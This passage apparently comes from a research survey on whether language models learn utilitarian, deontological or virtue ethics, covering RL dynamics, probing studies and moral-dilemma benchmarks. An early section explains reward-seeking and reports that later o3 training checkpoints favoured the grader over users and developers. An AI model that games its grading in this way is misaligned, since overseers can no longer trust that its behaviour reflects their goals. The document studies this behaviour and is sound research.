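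Even with such a test, the speed at which a model learns each reward would be a poor measure of the theory's simplicity. The experimenters choose the size of the penalty, and a larger penalty usually gives a stronger signal. The utilitarian reward also provides a signal in every round, while the deontological one provides none in many rounds. A fair comparison would have to match the two rewards in size and frequency.

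### Does varied training favor general strategies?

An agent that trains on a single game can do well with a habit that works only in that game. In a well-known example, a program earned a reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around during training would make that habit unreliable. Developers train current models on many different tasks, which could favor strategies that work on all of them.

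*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for describing which traits spread during reinforcement learning and why. The framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model thinks about how its work will be graded and aims for a high grade.

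An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, explains the idea with a simpler model. Let p be the probability that a model reasons about its reward on a given attempt. Let r be its average reward when it does, and s its average reward when it relies on skills specific to the task. Its expected reward is then

p × r + (1 − p) × s.

With a step size of 1, training raises the log-odds of reward-seeking at a rate of p(1 − p)(r − s). So reward-seeking spreads only if it earns more than the local skills do (r > s), and it spreads slowly at first because it is rare (p is small). If p is 0.001, r is 0.7 and s is 0.5, the rate is about 0.0002. The corresponding rate for the local skill is about s(1 − s), or 0.25, more than a thousand times as high, so the local skill will catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

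The same amount of training could instead be divided among 1,000 environments, with reward-seeking transferring perfectly between them and local skills not transferring at all. Every attempt would still contribute to reward-seeking, so the push toward it would stay at 0.0002. Each local skill would get only a thousandth of the training, so the push toward it would fall to 0.00025, nearly the same as for reward-seeking. In the post's simulations, reward-seeking needs more environments to win out over local skills when it is rarer at the start.

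The post warns against taking this model too seriously. The model sorts every attempt into one of two types, adds up the effects of different environments, and assumes that learning local skills doesn't make reward-seeking more effective. One reader added that some general skills, such as arithmetic, have nothing to do with reward-seeking. Training on varied environments favors anything that transfers well between them and earns reward.

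A moral disposition could spread in the same way. A habit of considering everyone affected applies to medical questions, business decisions and arguments between friends, whereas a rule about patient consent applies mainly to medical questions. But varied training strengthens a habit only if the habit earns more reward than the alternatives. If graders reward refusals to sacrifice one person for five, varied training will strengthen whatever general habit leads to those refusals and weaken concern for total welfare, no matter how widely that concern applies.

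The evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader favored one behavior and its users or developers favored another, then checked which behavior it chose. Later versions chose the grader's more often. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and did not find the effect. Both results are consistent with the toy model, in which the outcome depends on how common reward-seeking was at the start, how much reward it earned, and how varied the training was.

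## What probes find inside language models

Two models can compute the same moral verdicts in different ways, so researchers also examine a model's internal activity. If one moral theory's verdicts were much easier to work out from that activity than another's, that would be evidence about which theory is simpler for this kind of learner.

### How a linear probe works

Most of this research uses linear probes. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that Bürger and colleagues trained in 2024 to detect truth. They gave a language model true and false statements and recorded the numbers in its intermediate layers as it processed each one. Then, without changing the language model, they trained a simple classifier to predict from those numbers alone which statements were true.

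The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. If h is the list of numbers for a statement, w is the list of weights and b is a constant, the probability of "true" is

1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Training adjusts only the weights w and the bias b. At each position in a text, a layer of Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B produces 8,192 numbers, so a probe on that layer has 8,192 weights and one bias. The weights define a direction, and the further the model's activity lies in that direction, the higher the probability the probe assigns to the statement being true.

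High accuracy on new statements shows that the activity contains information about truth that a weighted sum can extract, but it doesn't show that the model uses that information. A model may give a wrong answer while a probe on its middle layers correctly marks that answer as false. To test whether the information is used, researchers steer the model by adding the probe's direction to its activity as it runs, then check whether its answers change.

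A probe can also succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, which they treated as tests of deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning. Their probes identified the type of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. But each type came from a single benchmark, so a probe that recognized the benchmark would have done just as well. When they removed information about the source and format of the questions, accuracy fell to chance.

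The experiment's design explains part of that drop. Each type of reasoning came from its own dataset, so removing one also removed the other. The model may still process the three types differently, but an experiment with one dataset per category can't determine whether it does. Most probing of moral theories has used that design.

### Counting bits instead of mistakes

A flexible probe can also learn a task by itself, with little help from the representation. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, illustrate this with ELMo, an early language model. One probe learned to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. Another learned random labels, which stayed the same wherever a word appeared. At ELMo's lowest layer, the probe for random labels was more accurate (96.3 percent) than the probe for real ones (93.7 percent).

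Voita and Titov propose instead to measure how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The total in this method, called MDL probing, includes the bits needed to convey the probe. Random labels did far worse by this measure, taking 302 kilobits at the lowest layer, compared with 173 for the real labels, and 515 compared with 96 one layer up.

The easier of their two methods is the online code. The sender and the receiver first agree on a type of probe and a way to train it. The sender transmits a first block of labels uncompressed, and both train a probe on that block. The sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With K possible labels and t labels in the first block, the total length is

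t log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The sum runs over all the later labels yᵢ, xᵢ is the representation of case i, and p is the probability from the probe trained on the earlier blocks.

Suppose two moral properties each have 1,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe ends up 95 percent accurate on both. Its predictions stay at chance until it has seen 50 labels for the first property and 800 for the second. Encoding a label takes 1 bit when predictions are at chance, and about 0.286 bits when they are well calibrated and right 95 percent of the time. The first set of labels therefore takes 50 + 950 × 0.286, or about 322 bits, and the second takes about 857, a difference that final accuracy does not show.

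The other method, the variational code, counts the bits for the probe's weights directly, storing each weight only as precisely as the task requires. The two methods gave similar results.

MDL probing would measure how long a description of a moral theory's verdicts has to be, given the representations the model already has. Marty and colleagues used a similar calculation to predict which feature of an image a network would rely on.

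Nobody seems to have used minimum description length (MDL) probing to compare moral theories, and the studies of those theories mostly report accuracy. The method is still in use, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) includes an implementation. The closest application may be *SocioProbe* (2022), which uses it to examine what language models learn about sociodemographic groups.

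### The questions behind the accuracy figures

Many of these studies take their cases from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. Crowdworkers wrote most of the examples, in five categories:

| Category | What the model sees | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | A short scene and a character trait | Whether the trait fits the person in the scene |
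| Utilitarianism | Two scenes | Which is more pleasant for the person in it |
| Deontology | A request and an excuse, or a role and a supposed duty | Whether the excuse or duty is reasonable |
| Justice | A reason for treating someone differently, or a claim about what someone deserves | Whether the reason or claim is reasonable |
| Commonsense morality | A first-person account of an action | Whether the action was clearly wrong |

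None of these tasks requires working out what a moral theory implies. One utilitarianism item compares a first date during which the person's mother insists on text messages with one where she insists on coming along. Answering it requires some knowledge of what people enjoy, but it doesn't require weighing one person's welfare against another's. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, make the same complaint about the other categories. A rule utilitarian can care about duties, and any plausible theory addresses character, so a model could do well in all the categories whichever theory it followed.

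Hendrycks and colleagues also left out moral dilemmas because they wanted clear-cut examples. They discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. This is sensible for a test of basic moral knowledge, but it removes the cases on which moral theories disagree, such as Transplant.

### Six models, five categories

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on ETHICS in six models with between 4 billion and 72 billion weights. Each category had its own form of question, and the probe had to predict the correct answer from the model's activity at the end of the prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy was about 95 percent for virtue ethics and 84 percent for utilitarianism. In the smaller models, too, accuracy tended to be highest for virtue ethics and lowest for utilitarianism.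 Probes on Gemma-3-4B, which had no instruction tuning, still reached 80 to 90 percent, so the relevant information can come from pretraining alone.

Xu and colleagues suggest that models encode fixed patterns of character more readily than evaluations that depend on outcomes. If so, virtue ethics might be simpler for a language model to represent than utilitarianism. But the way the dataset was made could also explain their results.

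Every virtue scene comes with five traits, only one of which fits, so always answering "doesn't fit" would be right about 80 percent of the time. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports a higher proportion in its sample, where a single answer was correct for 88.3 percent of virtue items. For utilitarianism, Xu and colleagues randomized which scene came first, so a constant answer is right half the time.

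If their virtue test set kept the 80 percent proportion, the probe's 95 percent removes three-quarters of the errors that a constant answer would make. The utilitarianism probe removes 68 percent of them, which is nearly as good. With the proportion in the sample by Huang and colleagues, the figure for virtue ethics would drop to 57 percent and the order would reverse. (Xu and colleagues gave both answers equal weight in training, but that doesn't change what a constant answer would score.)

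The utilitarianism labels are also noisy. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who trained as philosophers, relabeled 100 of the pairs. They disagreed with the crowdworkers on about 19 percent and thought 17 percent needed more context to answer. A probe that matches the official labels 84 percent of the time agrees with those labels about as often as the two philosophers did, so there may be little room for improvement. Comparing two scenes may also be a harder task, since the model has to evaluate both and keep track of their order, while a virtue item only requires matching a word to a scene.

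### Transfer and conflict between probes

Xu and colleagues also tested each probe on the other four categories. In Llama-3.3-70B, the deontology probe got 67 percent of the virtue items right, but the commonsense probe got 51 percent of the justice items right, about chance. The probes' confidence generally stayed high even when they failed. The researchers conclude that the models don't reduce ethics to a single scale from good to bad, because a probe for such a scale should transfer equally well to every category.

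But "yes" doesn't mean "good" in every category. When a man in a virtue scene shuts the elevator door on someone running toward it, the correct answer for the trait "rude" is yes. In the utilitarianism items, the label records whether the more pleasant scene came first or second. A perfect scale of good and bad would be little help with either, so we should expect uneven transfer even from a model that had only such a scale. The 67 percent accuracy for virtue ethics may even be lower than the score from giving the same answer every time.

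The most intriguing result concerns cases where two probes disagree. Let p_d and p_u be the probabilities that the deontology and utilitarianism probes assign to the same answer. A probe's confidence c is twice the distance of its probability from 0.5, and the conflict score is

|p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u).

For example, probabilities of 0.95 and 0.10 give a score of 0.85 × 0.8, or 0.68. If the second probability is 0.45 instead, the score is 0.05, because that probe's output is close to 0.5.

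Xu and colleagues took scenarios with high and low scores, had the model answer each one ten times with a good deal of randomness, and measured how much its answers varied. Answers were less stable when there was more conflict, with a correlation of 0.36 in Mistral-7B, 0.29 in Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.32 in Llama-3.3-70B. Conflict therefore accounts for roughly 8 to 13 percent of the variation in stability. Leaving out the scenarios with middling scores tends to make a correlation look stronger than it would be over the full range.

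The utilitarianism probe learned to tell which of two scenes is more pleasant, so its output for a question about an excuse is not a utilitarian verdict on that excuse. Nor does that output show that utilitarian and deontological views compete inside the model.

After submitting the paper, Xu and colleagues rephrased the test scenarios without changing the meaning, and found that the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the old ones. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred answer A or answer B, but did not make its moral answers more accurate. The researchers also had not controlled for difficulty, and a confusing scenario could make the probes disagree and also make the model's answers vary. They still regard the transfer patterns as a robust description, but given the paraphrase result, the patterns may reflect five different styles of question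 rather than different representations of morality.

### Asking about rules and asking about consequences

*Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) comes closer to a fair comparison because every answer is a verdict on whether an action is acceptable. Some questions mention a rule that applies to the action, and others ask about its effects on the people involved. Shi trained probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights and found two almost unrelated directions, one for the kind of question and one for whether the correct verdict was permissive.

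The probe for the kind of question scored 100 percent on test items built from the same templates, but so did a classifier that saw only which words each question contained. On 32 new questions that Shi wrote by hand, the probe got 19 right, hardly better than guessing, while a simple keyword search got 24. The direction also did not predict how a model would reason when the question favored neither style (r = −0.06).

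Ten of the hand-written scenarios have opposite correct answers depending on whether the question is about a rule or about consequences. Steering one model by adding the direction raised its score on the rule questions from four out of ten to seven and left its score on the consequence questions at eight. Shi treats this result as suggestive because there are so few items. Shi also avoids the names of the moral theories, arguing that a model whose activity separates the two kinds of question has distinguished two ways of being asked but has not adopted a theory.

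### One moral direction or several?

The search for moral directions began with *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, which described a single "moral direction" in BERT, an early language model from Google. Phrases for actions that people approve of lay toward one end, and phrases for actions they condemn lay toward the other. Such a direction does little to distinguish between moral theories, because they mostly agree about familiar actions. A single direction can also represent something that takes a very long description.

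Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, looked for six moral foundations in language models. They come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account on which people's moral judgments draw on concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The foundations describe what people care about but, unlike moral theories, don't specify what to do when those concerns conflict. A utilitarian and a deontologist could both care about harm and still disagree about Transplant, the case in which a surgeon can kill one patient and use the organs to save five others.

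For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from otherwise similar neutral ones. He then compared the six directions using the cosine of the angle between each pair, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a model with about a billion weights, the average cosine was 0.26, equivalent to an angle of 75 degrees. The average for six non-moral concepts, including tense, topic and sentiment, was only 0.013. So the moral directions are distinct but have something in common.

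The moral probes may have something other than morality in common. Moral sentences are often emotional, and Reblitz-Richardson didn't include a control set of emotional but non-moral sentences to separate the two. The choice of neutral sentences also affects how similar the probes are. When all six non-moral probes used the same neutral sentences instead of closely matched ones, their average cosine rose to 0.53, well above the average for the moral probes.

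The directions took shape early in pretraining. At the start, the average cosine between them was 0.06 and the probes were no better than chance. After 2,000 training steps, the cosine had reached 0.31 and the probes were 87 percent accurate. The cosine peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 steps and had fallen to 0.29 by step 36,000, while accuracy stayed around 97 percent. The model seems to first learn what the moral topics share and then separate them a little. This fits the pattern of learning crude distinctions before fine ones, although the later decline is small.

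Reblitz-Richardson also made 300 dilemmas that each set one foundation against another. In one, a nurse breaks protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain, which pits care against authority. If a model represented this dilemma as a mixture of the two concerns, the dilemma's direction would lie in the plane containing both of their directions. About 12 percent of its squared length lay in that plane, compared with 4 percent for planes made from unrelated foundations. The two foundations contributed almost equally.

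Reblitz-Richardson interprets this balance as a sign that the model represents the conflict without having resolved it. But the probes learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral text, and a detector for conflicts between care and authority should draw on both concerns regardless of the model's eventual answer. Most of the other 88 percent may reflect the dilemmas' storytelling style.

The samples were small, with 32 pairs of sentences per foundation for training and eight for testing, so even a perfect test score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 79 percent. When Reblitz-Richardson derived directions from 30 published vignettes instead, they were only weakly aligned with the originals, with cosines between 0.07 and 0.21.

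Moral Foundations Theory also predicts that care, fairness and liberty should form one group and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. Reblitz-Richardson found no sign of this, but the test was too weak to count against the theory. There are only ten ways to split six foundations into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value was 0.10, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, by contrast, that models learn during pretraining the same separation of moral concepts that appears in human-labeled text.

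### Moral reasoning in steps

Huang and colleagues used probes to track which moral theories a model appeals to as it reasons. They asked GPT-5, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to work through 1,200 scenarios in four steps. Another language model then divided 100 points for each step among five theories: Kantian deontology, act utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreements between people. The top-scoring theory changed in about 56 percent of the transitions between steps and stayed the same throughout in only about 17 percent of the answers.

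These changes may be smaller than they sound. An even split would give each theory 20 points, and the leading theory at each step averaged only 23 to 29, so the lead can change when one theory falls from 26 points to 24 and another rises from 24 to 26. All three models leaned toward utilitarianism at the third step, but the instructions for that step were to evaluate the situation from multiple perspectives, which may encourage them to weigh benefits against harms.

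The point scores are hard to check. Three human annotators scored a sample of steps, and their scores had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the language model's. This is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears, because an even split of points has a similarity of 0.82 with a split of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0.

The probes predicted the division of points from the activity of the two open models. Their error was 17 to 22 percent lower than that of a baseline whose only input was which step was being analyzed. They worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen. Since the researchers recorded the activity just after the model had written the step, the probes may have detected the wording of the text rather than a theory behind it. In Qwen, answers that stuck to one theory were already slightly more accurate than the others, and steering widened the gap from 2.8 to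 4.0 percentage points. In Llama, steering reduced a gap of 1.3 points to roughly zero.

In a separate experiment, Huang and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to reason step by step through 100 scenarios. The models agreed with the benchmarks' answers 60.8 percent of the time when they could mix theories, and 53.4 percent when they had to use a single theory. The benchmarks mostly record common-sense judgments, so one theory may fit them less well than a mixture does.

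### A test with matched cases

A fair test would use the same cases for every theory and change only the labels. The model's activity would then be identical for all the theories, so differences in length, format or wording between datasets couldn't explain the results. Suppose every case describes an operation that helps some people and harms others to the same degree, with or without the consent of those harmed. A welfare rule permits the operation if it helps more people than it harms. A consent rule, a crude piece of deontology, permits it if everyone harmed has agreed.

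| People helped | People harmed | Consent | Welfare rule | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | Yes | Right | Right |
| 5 | 1 | No | Right | Wrong |
| 1 | 5 | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| 1 | 5 | No | Wrong | Wrong |

If the four types of case are equally common, each rule judges half of the operations to be morally right, so always giving the same answer is correct half the time under either rule. The rules disagree on half the cases, so knowing one rule's verdict doesn't help predict the other's. Researchers could generate thousands of cases with varied numbers and settings, run a language model on each, and compute the online code for both sets of labels. They should reserve some wordings for the test, since paraphrasing disrupted the probes of Xu and colleagues. They should also repeat the measurement on an untrained network to see how much of the result comes from pretraining.

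Suppose the welfare labels for 4,000 cases take 1,400 bits and the consent labels take 900. The consent rule would be 500 bits shorter in this model's terms, but the reason might be unrelated to morality. Non-moral cases with the same structure would help explain the gap. For example, a warehouse might ship red and blue boxes, with or without a signature. If "more red than blue" took 1,300 bits and "signed" took 850, then 450 of the 500 bits would probably come from the greater difficulty of comparing two numbers. The consent rule's advantage would still affect what the network learns, though it would depend on how the cases were presented.

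Researchers could also use the results in Marty and colleagues' formula for when a network switches from one rule to another. The developers of OLMo-2, the model family in Reblitz-Richardson's study, published 37 checkpoints from early pretraining, so researchers could find out which rule's code becomes short first.

Virtue ethics would be harder to include, because no formula gives its verdicts. The labels would have to come from people judging what a wise and kind person would do, and they would sometimes disagree. If even 5 percent of 4,000 labels were random errors, encoding those errors would take more than 1,100 bits, over twice the gap between the other two rules in the example. This noise alone would make virtue ethics look complicated. To compensate, researchers could estimate the error rate by having several people judge the same cases, then flip the same share of the other theories'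 labels at random.

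## Which moral theory language models' judgments follow

A language model may contain the information needed to apply several moral theories without following any of them, so researchers also study the verdicts it gives. A single verdict reveals little about which theory a model follows, since utilitarians and many deontologists would both turn a runaway trolley away from five people and onto one. The theories give different verdicts in the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. If the deaths are the only effects, a utilitarian should push him. Someone who refuses ever to cause a death would neither turn the trolley nor push the man, and someone who follows the doctrine of double effect would turn the trolley but not push.

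### The lever and the footbridge

In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (2025), Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl compared two OpenAI models on both dilemmas. They found that o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which doesn't. They asked each question in only one way, mentioning the dilemma by name and asking "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four OpenAI models and added three other wordings. One of these described the scenario in full:

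| Model | Pulls the lever: original / described | Pushes the man: original / described |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% / 100% | 7% / 0% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100% / 100% | 2% / 71% |
| o3 (reasoning) | 86% / 94% | 5% / 43% |

GPT-4o refused or evaded the question 69 percent of the time with that wording, so its 14 percent doesn't show that it objects to pulling the lever. When the question described the scenario, it always chose to pull the lever and never to push the man. The doctrine of double effect recommends the same choices, which require a more complicated rule than either "save the most lives" or "never kill". The reasoning models came closer to utilitarianism, but only with some wordings. GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason first, called the push permissible 92 percent of the time when asked whether it was "morally permissible", but endorsed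 pushing at most 7 percent of the time with any other wording.

The answers also varied by date. On March 5, 2026, GPT-4o pulled the lever in 30 percent of its answers to the original question. Nine days later it did so in 14 percent, although the model version and the wording were the same. Himmelreich suspects the cause was a change in the software OpenAI runs around the model.

### Telling a model which theory to use

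In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 27 trolley problems to 14 models from six companies, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. Each model answered every problem ten times, once with no moral outlook specified and once for each of nine outlooks it was told to adopt, and explained every answer.

| Outlook | Pulled the lever | Explanation conflicted with the answer |
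|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 82% | 5% |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 5% |
| Altruism | 76% | 6% |
| Fairness and equality | 67% | 6% |
| None specified | 66% | 8% |
| Deontology | 63% | 14% |
| Egoism | 61% | 8% |
| Safety first | 44% | 7% |
| Obeying the law | 37% | 7% |
| Family loyalty | 31% | 9% |

Asking for utilitarianism raised the rate by 16 points, but asking for deontology lowered it by only 3 points, or about 11 of 378 answers. Deontology also produced the most conflicts between explanation and answer. Ding and colleagues attribute these to explanations that cited a rule, such as never harming innocent people, when the answer was based on consequences.

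The rates are a poor measure of how utilitarian the answers were, because pulling the lever isn't always the utilitarian choice. The problems come from the collection *Absurd Trolley Problems*, and one asks whether to sacrifice a cat to save five lobsters. Models sacrificed the cat 41 percent of the time with no outlook specified, but only 29 percent of the time when the specified outlook was utilitarian. A utilitarian who thinks a cat's life contains far more welfare than a lobster's could defend sparing the cat. Each model also answered each combination only once, so the experiment doesn't measure how much its answers vary by chance.

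### Helping, harming and doing nothing

People who are willing to sacrifice one person to save five can also have selfish or even antisocial attitudes, which are not utilitarian. Psychologists therefore use a questionnaire, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, that separately measures two views a consistent utilitarian accepts. Impartial beneficence is the view that people should help others as much as they can, whoever they are. Instrumental harm is the view that harming some people is acceptable when it does more good overall.

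Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues (2025), in *The Greatest Good Benchmark*, gave this questionnaire to 15 older models, rewording the instructions to cancel out biases toward particular answers. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and a sample of the public had averaged 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm. Google's Gemini Pro 1.0 scored 5.82 and 1.65, so it accepted the utilitarian view of beneficence but rejected the utilitarian view of harm. Marraffini and colleagues describe this pattern as typical, but rejecting harm was more common than supporting beneficence. Of the 11 models that answered consistently about harm, ten scored below the public. On beneficence, GPT-4 scored 3.64, about the same as the public, and Claude 3 Opus scored lower, at 3.13.

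A model's judgments might reject harm because they follow moral rules or because they favor inaction. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared these possibilities in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024). They gave 22 realistic dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. In nine dilemmas, self-interest conflicted with the common good, and the models' answers were more altruistic than the people's. In the other 13, a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning, and the models usually recommended doing nothing. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that the models leaned toward inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

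The models' tendency to recommend standing by is a poor fit for deontology, since duties such as keeping a promise often require people to act. The models also went further than the human learners who assumed that rules didn't cover omissions and so thought standing by was allowed.

In a second study, with 474 new participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and found that most models also favored answering "no". A model with this bias can recommend an act when asked whether to refrain from it, and advise against the same act when asked whether to do it. The participants showed no such bias. Both of the models' biases appeared again in a third study, which used everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

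### Separating a view from a habit of answering

Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgments don't hold up.

Haonan Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, shows how to separate a model's view from its habits. Suppose a model says yes 30 percent of the time when asked whether it approves of breaking a promise to save lives, and says yes 10 percent of the time when asked whether it opposes doing so. The first question suggests that it supports breaking the promise 30 percent of the time, and the second suggests 90 percent. If p₁ and p₂ are these two rates of support, the model's stance is

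p₁ + p₂ − 1 = 0.3 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.2,

and its pull toward the word "yes" is

p₁ − p₂ = 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.

Both numbers can range from −1 to 1. This model slightly favors breaking the promise, but has a much stronger habit of saying no.

Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas, using 1.35 million questions. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered without reasoning first, the word "yes" and its position on the page had a combined pull of −0.91 on its answers. GPT-5.6-Luna seemed almost unbiased on yes-or-no questions, but with neutral labels it showed a bias of 0.42 toward the affirmative verdict, whichever course of action that verdict supported. Every model showed some kind of bias, including the newest.

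Despite these biases, the models' judgments were fairly stable. Huang also had the models rate each course of action separately on numerical scales, varying the wording and the direction of the scale. The difference between the two ratings gave a score from −1 (follow the moral rule) to 1 (follow the costs and benefits). For a given dilemma, this score typically had a spread of only about 0.14 across formats. When models instead wrote their decisions as free text and another model classified them, the results closely matched the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

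Every model's stances ranged from strong support for the rule in some dilemmas to strong support for the better outcome in others, and the models broadly agreed on which dilemmas favored which. So these recent models neither follow the rule every time nor simply add up harms and benefits every time. They could still be following a subtler theory, since a threshold deontologist also breaks rules when enough is at stake, and a sophisticated utilitarian considers effects that a simple tally leaves out.

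### The reasons models give

*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) examines models' reasons as well as their choices. In each of its 640 dilemmas, a self-driving car with failed brakes can save only one of two groups. The groups had one to five members and varied in age, gender, social status and fitness. Models either reasoned before choosing or explained their choice afterward. Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted their reasons into 16 types, eight labeled consequentialist and eight deontological.

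Reasoning before choosing made models' choices look more utilitarian but their reasons less so. On a scale from 0 (always saving the smaller group) to 1 (always saving the larger), models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they didn't. About 53 percent of their reasons were consequentialist when they reasoned first, compared with about 62 percent when they explained a choice they had already made.

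Part of this may come from the labels. Samway and colleagues count egalitarianism as deontological, but models that appealed to it more often also saved the larger group more often. That would make sense if the models argued for saving five criminals over one doctor because every life counts equally, which is also a premise of classic utilitarianism. The reasons models gave before choosing predicted their choices better than the reasons they gave afterward. The later reasons may be rationalizations, but the earlier ones don't necessarily show how a model reached its answer either.

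The reasons models gave also depended on the dilemma. Every model gave more consequentialist reasons when the groups differed in size than when they were equal, and the gap was larger in more capable models. Counting lives doesn't favor either of two equal groups, so in those dilemmas models cited fairness or suggested choosing at random.

Studies disagree about whether larger models lean consequentialist or deontological. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* tested 52 models on similar car dilemmas and found that proprietary models and the larger open ones were fairly close to human judgments, including in preferring to save more lives. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study by Yuan and colleagues that tested 20 models on 1,730 dilemmas between two defensible values and found that larger models were more deontological. Models chose truth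 over loyalty 93 percent of the time and kept to such preferences even when told of bad consequences. The dilemmas may explain the difference, since saving the larger group in a crash breaks no obvious rule, while lying for a friend does. Even the best models in Yuan's study gave the same answer to different versions of a dilemma only 60 to 80 percent of the time.

### Preferences that fit a utility function

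Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether a model's choices fit together at all. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made 23 models choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and looked for the values that best predicted the choices. In their formula, the probability that a model prefers x to y is

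Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better on average and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 percent of the time.

The formula fit better for more capable models. Their preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle.

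A model can have a utility function without being utilitarian, because a utility function can represent any consistent ranking of outcomes, including one that puts every outcome containing a lie at the bottom. GPT-4o's ranking implied trading about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which broke the utilitarian rule that everyone counts equally.

That last result depends on forcing the model to choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of countries with GPT-4o and again found unequal values when the model had to favor one side. When it could answer "no preference", it did so for every pair. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models answered "equal preference" or "depends" to between 48 and 100 percent of questions about their preferences when allowed to. Still, Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders of the options, so a model with no leaning shouldn't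 produce a consistent ranking even when forced to choose. The ranking probably reflects a real tendency, but not one the model would necessarily act on.

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) devised a harder test. Suppose religious freedom in a country can range from almost none to complete, in seven steps. If a model prefers more freedom, each step up should make it at least as likely to choose that country over some unrelated outcome. They built 100 such scales and had models compare every step with 30 other outcomes. On average, the model's preference never fell from one step to the next in 59.5 percent of the pairings of a scale with an outcome, even though the same models picked the better of two steps 97 percent of the time when they compared them directly.

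Larger models weren't always more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41 percent of the comparisons, the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini passed 54 percent, and Nano, the smallest version, passed 25 percent. Reasoning raised these scores to 59, 74 and 58 percent. A comparison fails if the model's preference dips even slightly, but passes if it stays flat. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80 percent, but its average preferences hardly changed from one step to the next.

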